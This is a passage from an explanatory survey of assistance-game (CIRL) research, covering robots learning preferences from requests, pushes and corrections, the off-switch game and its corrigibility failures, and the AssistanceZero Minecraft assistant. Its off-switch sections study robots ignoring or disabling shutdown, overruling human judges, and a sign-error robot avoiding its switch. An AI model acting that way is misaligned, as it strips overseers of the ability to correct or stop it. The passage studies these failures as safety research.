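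All three versions are CIRL games, but the robot needs only one answer from Alice, at the point where the recipes diverge, and it has to know that the answer is coming. It doesn't need contact with her at every step.

### When the human does not know what she likes

So far, we have assumed that Alice knows which pie she wants. But people often don't know their own preferences, and Leike and colleagues raised this objection to CIRL in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Alice may ask for apple every time because she has never had a good cherry pie. A robot that treats her requests as evidence of a settled preference will keep making apple pies and grow more confident that she prefers them.

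Reward modelling requires less of the human, who only has to recognise a good result, which is often easier than describing it in advance. Leike and colleagues also see an advantage in the separation that Shah criticises, because developers can work on what the machine should achieve independently of how it achieves it.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Chan and colleagues, shows that a robot can assist a human who doesn't know θ. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In each round of the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot makes the final choice, and only the human sees the reward.

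Suppose Alice and the robot have a pie every evening. If she knows what she likes and only makes random mistakes, the robot can serve whichever pie she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total loss then has a limit, however long this goes on. If she asks for cherry 60% of the time, apple 30% and blueberry 10%, and either of the others is one point worse than cherry, the limit is

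1/(√0.6 − √0.3)² + 1/(√0.6 − √0.1)² ≈ 24 points.

The same robot can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose she knows that apple is worth 0.5, and that cherry, which she has never tried, is worth 1 on 70% of evenings and 0 on the rest. She asks for whichever has the better average so far, and the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest request. She tries cherry first. If it is worth 0 that evening, which has a 30% chance of happening, she asks for apple the next evening and the robot serves it. She then gets no new evidence about cherry, so they have apple forever and lose an average of 0.2 points an evening compared with cherry. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a robot that follows her most frequent choice can get stuck this way.

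A robot designed to account for her learning can prevent this by occasionally serving a pie she didn't ask for. It might serve cherry on evenings 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, apple on a similarly spaced series of other evenings, and her most frequent request the rest of the time. She then keeps getting evidence about both pies, while the forced choices shrink as a share of the total. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per evening falls to zero if the pie she asks for most often is the one with the best average so far.

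They also computed good policies for a version in which the robot either chooses an arm itself or lets the human choose. When the human was still learning what she liked, the robot first tried arms on her behalf, then watched what she chose, and then settled on the best one. When she already knew what she liked, it skipped the trials. Here too the robot does useful work before the human has answered, but in this case the work helps her find out what her answer is.

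How well the pair does depends on how much the robot can learn from Alice's requests. Suppose cherry pie pleases Alice 70% of the time and apple pie 50%. She asks for the same pie again if she liked the last one and for the other if she didn't. Alone, she would have cherry on only 62.5% of evenings and lose 0.075 points an evening indefinitely. But the robot can tell from each request whether she liked the previous pie. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot helping someone who follows this rule can do as well as the best possible player who sees every reward directly.

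These results address part of the objection. Alice doesn't need to know her preferences at the start, as long as she can tell how much she likes each pie and her next request reflects that. If all the evenings count as one trajectory, her reaction to one pie comes in time to improve the next. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a later review of this work, calls the model probably the simplest assistance game in which the human is still learning about her rewards.

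But the robot needs a reasonable model of how she learns. If it wrongly assumes she already knows what she likes, it can leave her stuck with apple. She also receives an accurate reward after every round of the bandit, whereas Leike and colleagues were concerned with tasks whose results people struggle to evaluate even after seeing them. For example, a traveller can approve an itinerary and find out only at the airport that the connection is too short.

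## Pushing or switching off a robot during a task

Alice's pie robot found out what she wanted by asking, but someone standing next to a robot arm can correct it without waiting for a question. If the arm is carrying her coffee mug so high above the table that a fall would break it, she can push the arm down while it moves. She can act at any moment, so the interaction interval is about as short as it can be.

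Many robots treat a push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, a standard method, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way when she pushes and returns to the path when she lets go, so she has to hold it down until the mug reaches the table. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that the robot should learn from the push instead. If she had to intervene, the robot was probably wrong about what she wanted, and it can correct its estimate in time to improve the rest of the movement.

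### From a push to a new plan

In their model, θ is a list of weights on features of the movement, such as the height of the mug and the speed of the arm. The reward is the weighted sum of these features minus a penalty for the effort she spends pushing. The problem is again a POMDP, with her pushes as observations about θ. Solving it exactly would take too long for a moving arm, so after each push the robot does something quicker:

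1. It estimates the path she wants by bending the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push.
2. It compares the bent path with the planned one and adjusts its estimate of θ.
3. It uses the new estimate to replan the rest of the movement.

The adjustment in the second step is

new θ̂ = old θ̂ + α[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)],

where θ̂ is the estimate, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets how much one push counts. Suppose the planned path passes through ten points, each 40 cm above the table, so the heights add up to 4 metres. After the push, the heights along the bent path add up to 3.4 metres. If the weight on height was 0 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0.5 × (3.4 − 4) = −0.3. Height now lowers the reward, so the robot plans a lower path and stays on it after she lets go. These are weights in a reward function, not in a neural network, and they can change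 many times during one movement.

This shortcut leaves out some of what an ideal CIRL robot would do. The arm keeps a single best guess about θ instead of a full belief, and it never moves just to learn more about θ. If the person doesn't push, the path stays as planned and the estimate doesn't change, so the robot learns nothing from someone who watches it and is happy with what it does.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. In each of three tasks, a robot arm carried a cup for 15 seconds and made a different mistake: tilting the cup, lifting it too high or moving it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control. The researchers showed them the correct path beforehand and asked them to keep the arm on it with as little pushing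 as possible.

With the learning robot, people used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time pushing (F = 75.52), and the cup's movement was closer to the correct one (F = 21.85). All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot's understanding of them 5.1 on average, against 1.7 for the other robot. But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

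The robot's job was easier than it would be in a home, because it knew in advance that only speed and one other feature mattered, and the researchers had chosen the goal. With more features, a push can be ambiguous, since someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it by accident. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, therefore try to limit unintended learning from imprecise pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises learning from each push separately, because several pushes may make sense only together.

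### One formula for four kinds of feedback

Pushing an arm and comparing two recordings look very different, but a robot can interpret both as choices. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a formula for the probability that a person whose reward function is r chooses option c from a set C:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C.

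Here ψ translates an option into robot behaviour, so that the reward function can score it, and β is the person's rationality, as in the cooking game's Boltzmann model. The robot uses the formula to update its belief about r. What changes from one kind of feedback to another is the set of options and the translation:

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
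| Comparison | The two recordings on the screen | The recording itself |
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | The path itself |
| Push | Every push she could have given, including none | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Shutdown | Switching the robot off or doing nothing | Staying still from now on, or finishing the planned path |

For a comparison with β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF. In the other three cases, the person never sees a list of options, so the designer has to guess what her options were.

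Suppose the arm has an off switch and assigns a 20% probability to her objecting to the height of the mug. Finishing the movement is worth −10 if she objects and 5 if she doesn't, while stopping halfway is worth 0. With β = 0.5, someone who objects would switch the robot off 99% of the time, and someone who doesn't would do so 8% of the time. If she presses the switch, the probability that she objects rises from 20% to 77%. If she leaves it alone, the probability falls to about 0.2%. This second inference is valid only if she was watching and could reach the switch.

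Switching the robot off shows that the person prefers stopping to continuing, but not what she would have liked it to do instead. Pushing it also shows which way she wants it to move. Jeon and colleagues point out that her choice between the two is itself evidence, since someone who switches the robot off has decided not to correct it.

Like every Boltzmann model, the formula can lead a robot to infer a preference from a choice the person made out of ignorance. The formula doesn't depend on when feedback is given, so a robot can use it to interpret a push halfway through a movement or a comparison made a week later.

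### Evidence from the human's own work

People who are busy with a task may not want to stop and correct a robot. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on CIRL so that a robot can learn from what the person is already doing. The robot passes ingredients to a person, who assembles a pizza. Both know the recipe, but the robot doesn't know how she likes to work, such as whether she wants cheese on before sauce or only one ingredient on the table at a time.

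The same preference weights apply to her actions and the robot's. If she adds cheese while the sauce is also within reach, the robot can infer that it should bring cheese first next time. Candon and colleagues call this *implicit feedback*, and treat each of her actions as a choice from everything she could have done at that point. If only cheese is on the table, the robot learns much less from seeing her add it. She can also give explicit feedback by pressing a button to approve or reject what the robot has just done.

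In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with implicit feedback alone and 0.15 with both. The simulated human pressed the correct button at every step, which real people don't do. When 21 people each made three pizzas with a real robot, the errors ranked in the same order, at 1.01, 0.91 and 0.85, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A second measure, how often the robot would choose a wrong action, was 47% with buttons alone, 33% with implicit feedback alone and 36% with both.

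The researchers ran the learning method on the recorded data after the sessions. During the sessions, the robot followed the recipe without using an estimate of the person's preferences. The study suggests that useful evidence was available while people worked, but it didn't test whether a robot could use that evidence to improve the pizza they were making.

### When a robot gains from an off switch

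A robot arm can't stop a person from pushing it, but a more capable machine might be able to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when it would have a reason to do so. The robot in the game is considering one action and has three options. It can act without asking the human. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot, whose objective is to maximise that value, doesn't.

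Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

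Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

This is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. More generally, if the gain and the loss are the same size and the action is probably good, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure should ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, and one that is completely sure should ignore anyone who errs at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is prone to error, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain what she wants.

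The human's decision also has to depend on whether the action is good. If she flips a coin, ε is 0.5 and waiting for her decision is worth 1, half of what the robot would get by acting. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the human make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If she blocks 60% of good actions and allows 20% of bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 3.6 − 0.8 = 1.6 in the example, so the robot should act. If the rates are swapped, waiting is worth 2.4, so the robot should wait. Because the action is probably good, blocking good actions reduces the value of waiting more than allowing bad ones at the same rate.

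A designer could get the robot to leave its off switch enabled by making it very uncertain about its objective, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when robots had more actions to choose from.

The game has only one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes both assumptions. (A *corrigible* system lets people correct it or switch it off.) Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it stays on because it can still propose the other one in the next 99 rounds. Freedman and Gleave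 fix this by letting the human answer "wait". She can then reject one action without ending the game, and the robot can infer from an order to switch off that nothing else is worth doing either.

The robot will also ask less often if each question carries a penalty. With a perfect judge, asking gains 4 when the robot is 60% sure but only 0.1 when it is 99% sure. Freedman and Gleave note that an assistant that asked permission before picking up every mug would be practically useless. An assistant that acts without asking can still stop when told to, but the original game leaves out this option.

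Even a human who never makes mistakes may not be the right person to decide, if the machine knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

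| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. Her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with none.

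### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

So far the robot has known the true odds. The next table uses the earlier example's action, which is good 60% of the time, but here the robot can be wrong about the action or the human.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Robot's belief about her error rate | Her true error rate | What the robot does | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 5% | Waits | 5.5 |
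| 99% | 5% | 5% | Acts | 2 |
| 60% | 45% | 5% | Acts | 2 |
| 60% | 5% | 45% | Waits | 1.5 |

In the second and third rows, the robot bypasses a good judge because of a mistake in its beliefs, which is the kind of mistake an off switch is meant to guard against.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small rate of human error can make asking for approval worse than acting without it. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, and treats the hotel's value to the traveller as equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if the traveller always answers correctly, but less than 40 if she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

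Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time and she says no. The assistant then believes there is an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel. But booking would lose only 5 if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she doesn't, so its expected value is still about 2.8. An assistant that was free to ignore her answer would be willing to ask, but would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that an assistant can want to learn from people without deferring to them.

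If the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable, overruling the human can be reasonable too. Neth objects that designers turned to uncertainty about θ because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right starting beliefs are presumably just as hard to write down. The proof also assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and real systems may meet neither assumption.

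*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a programming error that the robot can't overcome by learning about θ. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has the wrong sign, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, so the robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the true result is −50. An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help, because continuing always looks better to the robot than stopping.

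If the robot has to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Carey tried rewarding the robot for being off. A large reward made it shut down even when nothing was wrong. When the reward equaled what the robot expected to get by continuing, it avoided the switch for even a tiny benefit.

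In the discussion of Freedman and Gleave's post, a contributor to the project replied that every method can fail if developers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. The discussion also included a suggestion to keep the robot uncertain about how people behave as well as about what they want. This would help with the case in the third row of the table, but not with Carey's sign error.

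Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi adds separate terms to the robot's utility function for deferring to humans and preserving their access to the off switch, and ranks both above the task. The robot then has a reason to obey even when it is sure the human is wrong. A self-driving car designed this way would also have a reason to obey a toddler riding in it, unless its designers limited who could give the order.

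## A Minecraft assistant that learns from corrections while building

The cooking robots had a handful of recipes to tell apart, and the robot arm was given the two features of its movement that mattered. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues train an assistant for a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a computer game in which players place and break cubic blocks. It can't see her plan, so it has to infer it from what she does, which includes breaking blocks that the assistant has put in the wrong place.

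### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each holds one of ten types of block, including air. At every step, the person and the assistant can each do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 actions, because placing a block means choosing both a location and a type, but most are impossible at any given moment. An episode ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

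Here θ is the plan of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues took the plans from a collection of houses that people had built for an earlier study, and kept some of them back for testing. If d(s, θ) is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the planned house, the shared reward for a step that leads to state s′ is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct block earns 1 point, whoever places it. A block placed where the plan has only air loses 1 point, and a block of the wrong type where the plan has another block scores 0. Breaking a correct block loses the point earned by placing it, so players can't gain points by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block.

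The problem is easier than it sounds, even with so many possible goals. Houses have floors, walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. Some jobs also need very little information. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof, much as Alice's robot could make the crust before it knew the filling.

### Why a standard algorithm learned to do almost nothing

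With the human's behaviour fixed, the assistant's problem is a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that runs many episodes and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't.

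At the start of training, an assistant places blocks almost at random. Suppose one block in 20 is right and the other 19 fill spaces that should be empty. Placing a block then loses 0.9 points on average (0.05 − 0.95), so training mainly teaches the assistant to stop placing blocks. Once it stops, it can't discover when placing a block would have been right.

The reward is also noisy because it includes the points the person scores, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point. PPO has to use this signal to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions.

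Laidlaw and colleagues tried more than 20 versions of PPO. The best one built 7.2% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own blocks and had some extra training to place the right type. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might then gain by preventing the person from building so that it can do the work itself. When they also trained an otherwise identical version to predict the plan, it built only 2.8%, so PPO apparently lacked a good way to turn predictions into actions.

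### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, handles prediction and action separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates sequences of moves, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. This requires information about what each move leads to and how the game will score it. The building assistant has neither piece of information, because the next state depends on what the person does and the score depends on her plan.

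AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, or heads, all based on everything that has happened so far in the episode:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the person could take next.

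In each simulation, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the human-action head, and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. It then uses the value head to estimate the remaining reward and updates the averages for all the actions that led there. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in tests, the assistant chooses an action, favouring those it simulated most often.

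To decide which action to simulate next, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's average result so far on a scale from 0 to 1, π(a) is its probability according to the policy head, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. In training, c is 1. Suppose the search has tried placing a stone six times, with Q = 0.5 and π = 0.6, and moving left three times, with Q = 0.4 and π = 0.3. Their scores are 0.76 and 0.63. An untried action, such as breaking a block, starts with the average result so far, 0.47. If its π is 0.1, its score is 0.77, so the search tries it next. The formula thus gives less promising actions an occasional chance.

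The goal head lets the assistant judge when to build. If it gives a location an 80% chance of being stone and a 20% chance of being air, placing a stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the chances are 30% stone and 70% air, the expected reward is −0.4, and the assistant should do something else. The simulated futures include the person's next moves and what the assistant would learn from them, so the search can also find that it is better to wait to build a wall until the person has shown where it ends.

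Training pushes the policy head towards the search's choices and the value head towards the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn to predict the true plan and the person's next action. The simulator contains the plan, so it can give the goal head the right answer for every location at every step. PPO learned from the total reward, which is a much vaguer signal. A further term in the training objective stops the goal head from fitting too closely to the most recent houses in training. Without this term, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to 18%.

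Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 episodes with a simulated human trained to imitate people. None of the test houses had appeared in training. Mistakes count against the assistant's share of the house.

| Assistant | House completed | Human place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
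| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair completed more of the house, and the simulated human did about a fifth less work. The trained assistant does just as well acting on the policy head alone (last row), so the search is useful mainly during training, when it provides better decisions for the network to imitate. Memory is essential, since a version of AssistanceZero without it built −0.6% of the house in a separate test. These results were measured in one game and don't come with a guarantee like the one Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for repeated signal-and-response games.

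### Where the people come in

The assistant trained for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in each of 256 copies of the game. That is about 8.2 million steps, or nearly 5,500 full-length episodes. Having people build alongside it for that long would have been impractical, so a program played the human.

That program learned from just 18 recorded episodes with five people. In nine of them, the person built alone. In the other nine, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan. The two could watch each other build but had no other way to communicate. Human input therefore enters at the beginning and the end of the process, but not while the assistant is training:

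| Stage | Who plays the human | What the human's actions change |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Five people | The weights of the simulated human |
| Training the assistant | The simulated human | The assistant's belief and its weights |
| Using the assistant | A real person | The assistant's belief |

The program updates the network's weights before an episode ends. After every 64 steps, it pauses all 256 games, updates the weights, and continues the same games with the new ones. A full-length episode spans about 23 updates. This is possible because the simulator has the plan from the first step and can score each block immediately.

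### Eight ways to simulate a person

Because the simulated human takes part in every training episode, any habits it has that real people don't share could mislead the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of the simulated human. Two of them, one trained with PPO and one with AlphaZero, learned to build houses from a visible plan as well as they could. The PPO version approximates the Boltzmann model. Three others used behaviour cloning (BC), which means learning to predict what a person in the recordings did next. Of these three, one learned from episodes in which people built alone, one from episodes with a helper, and one from both.

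The last three used piKL, which *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied to games including chess and Go. It runs a tree search for actions that earn more reward, but starts from a BC model's predictions, so the search stays close to what people do.

The table compares the models with real people. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each action the person took, so lower is better.

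| Simulated human | Cross entropy, people building alone | Cross entropy, people with a helper | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| BC, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| BC, with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| BC, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
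| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. PPO typically gave it a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The two models that aimed only for reward built far too fast and in ways people don't. The BC models predicted single actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated and led them into situations the recordings didn't cover. The piKL models predicted actions slightly less well than the BC models but built at nearly the speed of people.

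A designer can adjust this balance by changing the constant c in the search formula. A higher c gives more weight to the BC model's predictions. After ten minutes, piKL had built 82% of the house with c = 10 and 65% with c = 50. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30, which gave 75%.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated humans and tested it with the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-only models the worst. The BC model that used all the recordings best predicted people's next action, but it was not the best one to train with. This ranking comes entirely from simulation, since real people tried only the assistant trained with the piKL model that used all the recordings.

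The piKL human plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't choose actions to teach the assistant, though it may have picked up some habits from the recordings with a helper. In Milli and Dragan's terms, the assistant is learning to respond to a mostly literal human, which is the safer assumption if people vary in how much they teach. The simulated human still has a reason to correct mistakes, because breaking a misplaced block earns a point. The assistant can therefore learn what corrections mean without being deliberately taught.

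In the two-shape block game of Lazarski and Fisac, a robot that took the human literally could be impossible to correct, because she had one block left to place and no way to remove the robot's. The Minecraft player has much more control over an assistant that takes her literally, because she can break any block within reach and may have hundreds of steps left.

### One broken block

In an example of a correction on the *AssistanceZero* project page, the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps her break the others.

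As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the top row has ten blocks, and the goal head gives each an 80% chance of being stone in the plan and a 20% chance of being air. Breaking a block then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the assistant leaves the row alone. After the person breaks one block, the goal head might lower the chance of stone to 10% for the other nine. Breaking each of those now has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant starts removing them, which could save the person nine actions.

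Bajcsy and colleagues specified a formula for how a push changes the robot arm's estimate of θ. The Minecraft assistant's network instead learned to count one broken block against its neighbours from the houses and simulated people in its training. It can respond this way even without the search, because training taught the policy head to imitate the search's choices.

The network's weights stay the same throughout. The correction enters the history that the network receives as input, and the network's memory carries the effect forward to later steps. The assistant can therefore use the correction for the rest of the episode, but when the person begins another house, it starts from the same network as before and may build the walls too tall again.

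Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that was meant to do both. Gensyn, a company that builds a network for distributed machine learning, based BlockAssist on the AssistanceZero design and added a weight update after each episode. According to Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)*, this training ran on the player's computer and used the recording of that session. A block placed by the player could therefore change the assistant's prediction immediately, but could affect the weights only after the session ended. Gensyn no longer maintains the project.

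### Sixteen people and three helpers

To test whether the assistant could help real people, Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 participants and gave each a different house from the test set. Participants built their house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper. The order varied between participants to balance out practice effects, and nobody told them which assistant they had. None of the helpers, including the human, could see the plan.

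Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90% confidence intervals). They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections, and said the imitation-trained assistant was no help at all.

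Counting place and break actions is a fairly strict measure, because it includes the blocks participants broke to undo the assistant's mistakes. But it leaves out the time they spent watching the assistant and deciding whether to step in, which is part of the workload that Zou and colleagues wanted researchers to measure. The study was also small, and only one player represented human experts.

### A comparison without RLHF

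Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they didn't train an RLHF assistant. They compared AssistanceZero with assistants based on two earlier stages of language model training. The first stage was the equivalent of pretraining. They trained a network to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 episodes by a simulated human, without giving it the plans. The resulting assistant works like autocomplete, placing a block when it predicts with high confidence that the person would. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes before RLHF. They trained the same network further to imitate the experienced player in the nine recordings with a helper. This produced the imitation-trained assistant used in the human study, and the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to make it perform as well as possible.

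For this comparison, the piKL model trained on all the recordings played the human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out RLHF. First, researchers usually set it up for a single agent, and the standard techniques are hard to apply with a second player. Second, the Minecraft equivalent of comparing two versions of a chatbot's last message would be to compare single actions. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear how anyone would judge whether moving left was more useful than moving up. Third, language models trained with SFT alone often perform almost as well as those trained with RLHF.

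The first two reasons apply more to the usual way of doing RLHF than to the method itself. AssistanceZero already treats the simulated human as part of the environment, and an RLHF system could do the same. Instead of judging single actions, people could watch two half-minute recordings of building and say in which one the assistant helped more, much as the contractors compared Atari clips. As for the third reason, the SFT assistant had only nine episodes to imitate and built just 2.9% of the house, so RLHF had plenty of room to improve on it.

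The comparison therefore shows that millions of steps of practice with a simulated human produced a much better assistant than imitating a few recordings. It can't show that assistance games beat RLHF. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of human input during a run, because the person could act at every step with all of the assistants, and the SFT network also had a memory of the person's actions but hadn't learned to use it well.

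The choice of algorithm matters as much as the choice of game. PPO, widely used in RLHF, built at most 7.2% of the house even with the exact reward. An RLHF assistant trained with PPO on an approximate reward would probably have done badly too, but that would have been little evidence about the value of late human judgements. A fairer test would use the same simulated human and the same kind of search for both assistants, and would learn the reward for one of them from human comparisons.

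### Whether assistance games suit deep learning

Rohin Shah, whose pie example makes the case for assistance, has nevertheless doubted that assistance games offer a solution if powerful AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. Training a neural network amounts to searching a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well. The intelligent part is the program found, so to be a safe assistant, that program must itself stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But training only constrains how it behaves on the training inputs, and many programs could behave well on those, only some of which would reason like a CIRL robot.

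In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed how this can go wrong. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while accompanied by a bot that already knew the order. When they replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing points. During training, following the bot and visiting the spheres in the right order had been the same behaviour.

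They found something similar in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" So a model can learn to ask questions without learning to ask only when it lacks information.

Shah was also concerned that assistance games need probability distributions over enormous sets of possible reward functions, which researchers lacked good techniques for handling. AssistanceZero makes progress on this problem. Its goal head describes a belief about more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses with only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations.

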